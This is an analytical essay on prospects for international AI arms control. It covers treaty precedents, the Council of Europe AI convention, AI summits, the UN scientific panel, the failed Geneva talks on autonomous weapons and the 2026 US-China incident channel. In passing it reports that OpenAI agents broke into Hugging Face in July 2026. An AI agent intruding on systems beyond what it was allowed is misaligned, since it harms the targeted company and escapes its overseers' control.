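An average across such different subjects is a rough guide to a deal between two nuclear powers. The effect of any treaty is also hard to measure, because states choose which ones to join. Suppose 100 states sign a ban and 95 keep it. If 90 of those 95 never wanted the weapon, the ban changed the behaviour of only five. The 95% compliance rate is then almost no help in predicting how a state that badly wanted the weapon would behave. States also sign treaties they intend to break, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention.

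In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) finds that political upheaval, such as a change of leader or mass protests, can make arms control agreements between rivals possible because it leaves each side less sure of the other. The kind of agreement depends on what the rivals expected before the upheaval. If they had relied on an informal understanding, they start to worry that it won't last, so they hedge by writing it down and adding light monitoring. If they had expected to be deceived, they start to think the other side might now be sincere, and they take a calculated risk on an agreement with heavy monitoring.

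Vaynman tests this with statistics on agreements between adversaries and with four case studies. In one case, new leaders in India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration in February 1999 and promised to warn each other of missile tests. The agreement was a hedge with little monitoring, and did not stop the two countries from fighting in Kashmir that summer.

The INF Treaty is the main example of heavy monitoring. Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy, and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Ronald Reagan. Each government was unsure what the other would do, and Vaynman writes that this uncertainty probably made the treaty possible. Jervis, however, saw uncertainty about future leaders as a reason for states to distrust each other. Both can be right, because a state that already expects the worst from a rival may distrust it less after becoming unsure what it will do.

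Washington and Beijing expect each other to be deceptive about AI, so Vaynman's theory implies that a treaty between them would need heavy monitoring. Their best opportunity might come after a change of leadership in either country. But such changes are common and treaties between rivals are rare, so a new leader would at most create an opportunity. The two governments could use it only if inspection methods acceptable to both were ready in time.

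### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The treaty capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to stay within the limits.

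In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. When the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one instead. Before the expiry, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that both countries would be able to add hundreds of warheads to missiles they had already deployed, and that losing the exchange of information would push military planners to assume the worst.

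American governments have also tried to bring China into nuclear arms talks, and CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests that Vaynman's book holds lessons for that effort. China says its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Vaynman and Volpe expected China to refuse limits until it caught up, and thought a treaty on missiles would then be fairly easy to reach. They warned that even equality might not be enough for a treaty on technologies in the dead zone.

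New START shows a gap in their evidence, which covers whether states reached an agreement but not how long it lasted. Long-range missiles had the best prospects for an agreement of any modern weapon on their list, since outsiders can recognise them and they have few other uses. Yet every treaty that limited the American and Russian stocks has now ended, so a favourable technology can make an agreement possible without keeping both governments interested in it.

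Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, warn against concluding that bad relations make arms control impossible. They note that negotiations for the INF Treaty took place during a tense period. Arms control also continued despite cheating. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States kept negotiating new agreements even before the Soviets settled the dispute in 1989. However, the two sides signed the INF Treaty only after Gorbachev had begun to improve relations, so it is better evidence that talks can start in bad times than that they can succeed in them.

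### A limit on something civilians want

None of the four attempts would have restricted civilian uses much. The naval treaties did not limit merchant ships, and the Baruch Plan would have allowed nuclear power under international control. The bans on biological and chemical weapons let companies keep making medicines and fertiliser. A cap on AI training, however, would forbid some civilian products as well as military ones.

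Vaynman and Volpe know of no agreement to limit electricity, engines or semiconductors, and no serious attempt at one. They left such technologies out of their data partly because including them would have made their theory look better supported than it is. States had little to gain from limiting electricity. If advanced AI could destroy the countries that build it, they would have much to gain from limiting it, so the lack of a treaty on engines is poor evidence that an AI treaty must fail. But there is also no precedent for governments giving up so much civilian value for security.

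The nearest precedent may be an environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Civilians used these chemicals every day, but manufacturers could sell them substitutes that worked nearly as well. If a treaty capped the training of AI models, people could keep using existing models, but these would be a good substitute only if people did not expect the next generation to be much better. Governments and investors do expect this, which is why they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

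## What governments have agreed so far

Governments have not agreed to give up any part of that next generation. By early December 2026 they had written one AI treaty, which was not yet in force, and several declarations, and Washington and Beijing had reached some understandings.

| Instrument | Who takes part | Is it binding? | What it leaves out | How anyone checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
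| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories, including the United States but not China; two have ratified | Yes, once five have ratified | National defence and most research; national security, if a party wishes | Parties oversee and report on themselves |
| AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Different states each time | No | They create no duties | Nobody checks |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members | No | They create no duties | The panel assesses the science, not the states |
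| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, led by China | Its founding agreement probably binds members | Limits on AI are not among its stated aims | No known system |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | 128 states, including the United States, China and Russia | No rule yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Principles on responsible military AI, 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | No | They create no duties | Nobody checks |
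| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Apparently not | Which incidents count | Each side knows only whether the other calls |
| US-China understanding on military AI | The two governments | Apparently not | Anything short of a "major" action | Nobody checks |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. On 5 September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention requires each party to keep its public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must also ensure that people can complain if an AI system violates their rights, and must assess risks throughout a system's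 life.

For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. It also lists 21 signatories. The United States, then under Joe Biden, signed on the opening day along with Britain, Israel and the EU, but China has not signed.

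The convention is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the organisation's list for November shows no others. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Three more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least two member states. The convention will take effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If that ratification arrived in December 2026, the date would be 1 April 2027.

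It could easily take effect without either of the two states that matter most for AI, because Iceland, Andorra and San Marino would be enough to complete the five.

Even if the United States and China both ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, it would barely affect their largest projects. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run is research on a system that nobody can use yet, so a company could probably train a superintelligence without being covered by the convention.

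The Council of Europe's AI convention does not provide for parties to inspect one another. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body, reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and settles disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave on about three months' notice. This design is reasonable for a human-rights treaty, because people who suffer a violation have a motive to report it, but it would be poor for a cap on AI training, because the victims of a breach might learn of it too late.

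The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national defence and national security, as the rivalry view would lead us to expect. The national security exemption is the better evidence for that view, because nothing in the organisation's founding statute required it. The drafters had little choice about defence, which the statute already puts outside the organisation's remit.

### Summits, the UN and China's new organisation

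Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans. China did not sign the ministers' statement there. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 other countries signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration in February 2026.

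None of these texts is binding. The organisers called Bletchley a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and Delhi an "impact" summit, and the focus shifted from catastrophe towards investment and access. The Trump administration was more willing to sign in Delhi than in Paris, which suggests that agreement at these summits depends on asking little of governments.

In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the most specific AI commitments, such as adapting chatbots to a user's age, concerned children. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, which ministers had updated a month earlier.

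A 40-member UN scientific panel, chaired by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. The panel found that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. MIRI makes the same objection to a treaty that waits for test results. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. Such a panel can help governments reach the agreement about the danger that Stewart thought a treaty required, but it leaves them to decide what to do.

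The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. For most states, then, the attraction of an AI agreement would be access to the technology, as it was for the countries that joined the IAEA to get reactors.

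The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres asked in Barbados for a multilateral framework by November 2027, but his term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

China has built its own organisation around the demand for access to technology. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that no major Western democracy joined. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a way of denying countries technology.

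The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration. The group plans to test a system in Panama's ports that would record where shipments of chips and minerals come from, to speed them through customs. Such records could help an AI inspectorate find chips, though nobody has proposed using them for that.

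These two clubs make Belfield's proposal to trade access to chips for inspections harder to carry out. A country that can get technology from China or the United States by joining a club has less reason to let inspectors in. This now matters more for American chips than for Chinese ones, since China has few to spare, but Chinese companies already give away powerful models.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

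The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts landmines, incendiary bombs and some other arms. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, for more than a decade.

At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). They will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, reports that the talks ended with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that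 may carry no legal obligations. It also reports that more than 100 states had wanted a new law, and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

Stanciuc and the Guardian blame Russia for stopping the mandate, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. One objection was enough to stop it, so American opposition did not change the result, but it does make the United States less likely to join a treaty that the other states negotiate elsewhere.

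The consensus rule makes any agreement hard to reach. Suppose each of 128 states independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that nobody objected would be

0.99^128 ≈ 28%.

If each state had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 8%. States do not decide independently, and the great powers object more often than most, but the calculation shows why a proposal with overwhelming support can fail year after year.

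Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Campaigners against landmines did this in 1997 and campaigners against cluster bombs in 2008, and both treaties came into force. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. This would be a poor model for a cap on AI training, because those states run most of the training.

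A parallel series of summits on responsible military AI has been losing support, even though its texts are not binding. The United States and China both endorsed a call for action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the text and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China were not.

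These failures in Geneva weaken the cautious case for pursuing a rule on a single military use as an easier aim than a general treaty. They also suggest that verification isn't always the main obstacle, because the parties never got far enough to negotiate over inspectors.

### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed risks and global governance, according to Sun (2026) in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts and to keep export controls off the agenda.

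On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own summary of the meeting, so the two leaders had publicly agreed on one thing AI should not do. The statement was not a treaty and provided no way to check compliance. Neither government gave up much by making it, since neither was known to want AI to control its nuclear weapons.

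Donald Trump took office two months later. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi's return visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called Bessent and He's talks the first dialogue on AI. It presumably meant the first since the May agreement, because the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier.

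Trump and Xi described their aims differently that week. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg also pointed to a gap within the administration, with Trump rejecting controls in public while Bessent was proposing a formal channel with China.

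The White House gave the American account of the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its main points on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, were that the two countries would create a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting would take place by November. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

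Beijing confirmed much of this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Chinese officials have followed Trump's wording less closely. Xi's summit remarks, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), refer to "AI", as the foreign ministry had in May. The two governments' accounts therefore match on the channel but not clearly on its purpose. Xi wanted to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he wanted no change.

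Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what a notification would contain. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, it isn't clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, how soon, or in what detail. The 1963 hotline agreement, by contrast, was a signed memorandum with an annex that named the cable route and the equipment at each end.

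The alert channel between Washington and Beijing reverses the order that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed to the Security Council on 23 September. He said governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only after that create a global alert system. Starting with alerts was probably easier, since an alert system does not require either government to promise any restraint or admit an inspector. Amodei's first step would not have restrained either government much, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons however a state makes them.

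The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". American law limits what else he could offer. Tanner and colleagues note that Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The US government would have to change this policy before it could promise China that no American company would release an untested model.

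Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Ng described the meeting as warm and the improvement in relations as fragile (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

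The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that the leaders had agreed on a rule for military AI. He gave at least three versions of it, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- Humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

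The rule's effect would depend on which decisions it covered. If it covered every military decision, it would forbid drones that pick their own targets. If it covered only the launch of a major operation, a general could approve an invasion and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Almost any army would already comply with the narrowest version, because no general is likely to let software start a war on its own.

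Bessent cited no document, and AsiaOne's report mentions neither a signed text nor a joint statement. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the agreement is best treated as an oral understanding described by one side. An unwritten understanding is not a treaty under the Vienna Convention. If a text exists, the important words will be "major" and "involved".

Bessent spoke on the Friday, and the conference on autonomous weapons broke down in Geneva overnight. If Jurist is right about the American position there, the administration praised an understanding with Xi on human involvement within hours of helping to keep that principle out of international law. The two positions are compatible if Washington objects more to being bound than to the principle. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 is consistent with that explanation. In it, he ordered an update of the Pentagon's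 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of their tariff truce, which Ng says runs until 10 January 2027. The article mentions no plan to put the military understanding in writing or to add limits on AI. A published definition of a reportable incident would be a modest advance, and officials could write one without waiting for the leaders.

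### How the four views have done

The cautious view fits this record best, but only partly. Its supporters proposed incident channels, exchanges on testing and rules for individual military uses. The United States and China have now announced the channel, plan the exchanges, and may have agreed on a rule. However, the 1963 hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were signed texts with practical detail, while the AI versions are a fact sheet and a television interview. Small steps have also not reliably led to further ones. The Geneva dialogue stalled after one meeting, and no comparable step followed the nuclear statement for two years.

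The view that rivalry rules out binding limits comes a close second. Its predictions of talks without limits, export controls and exemptions for defence have all come true. Trachtenberg advised Washington to talk to its adversaries without negotiating, which is a fair description of American policy in 2026. The military understanding is the exception, because the two rivals apparently agreed on restraint in an area where they would be expected, on this view, to avoid any limits. It is weak evidence against the view while the rule is unwritten and nobody checks compliance. A signed version that covered individual attacks would be much stronger evidence.

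Supporters of this view also cannot explain why the United States turned down texts that gave China no advantage. The principles from A Coruña were non-binding and required no inspections. The administration's general dislike of international rules explains that refusal better than fear of China does.

No government has negotiated an AI agency like the IAEA, but this is weak support for critics of that model, because less strict designs have produced no limits either. The UN now has a scientific panel, one of the alternatives some researchers preferred, and it declines to recommend policy. The talks in Geneva failed because governments could not agree whether to negotiate a binding rule at all. The critics' points about software and inspection may matter a great deal one day, but they explain very little of what has happened so far.

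Advocates of a binding treaty have made the least accurate predictions. They expected fear of a shared danger to bring the great powers together. AI agents attacked a company in July 2026, and in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common rules, but Trump responded by rejecting new guardrails. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

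MIRI claimed only that an alarming event could create the political will, not that it already existed. Within three months of the July attack, the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents, one of the early steps on MIRI's list. Weisiger's account of arms control, in which leaders bargain once they have felt the harm of having no agreement, also fits these events better than Trachtenberg's. But the attack killed nobody, so it was a weak test of what the two governments would do after a real disaster.
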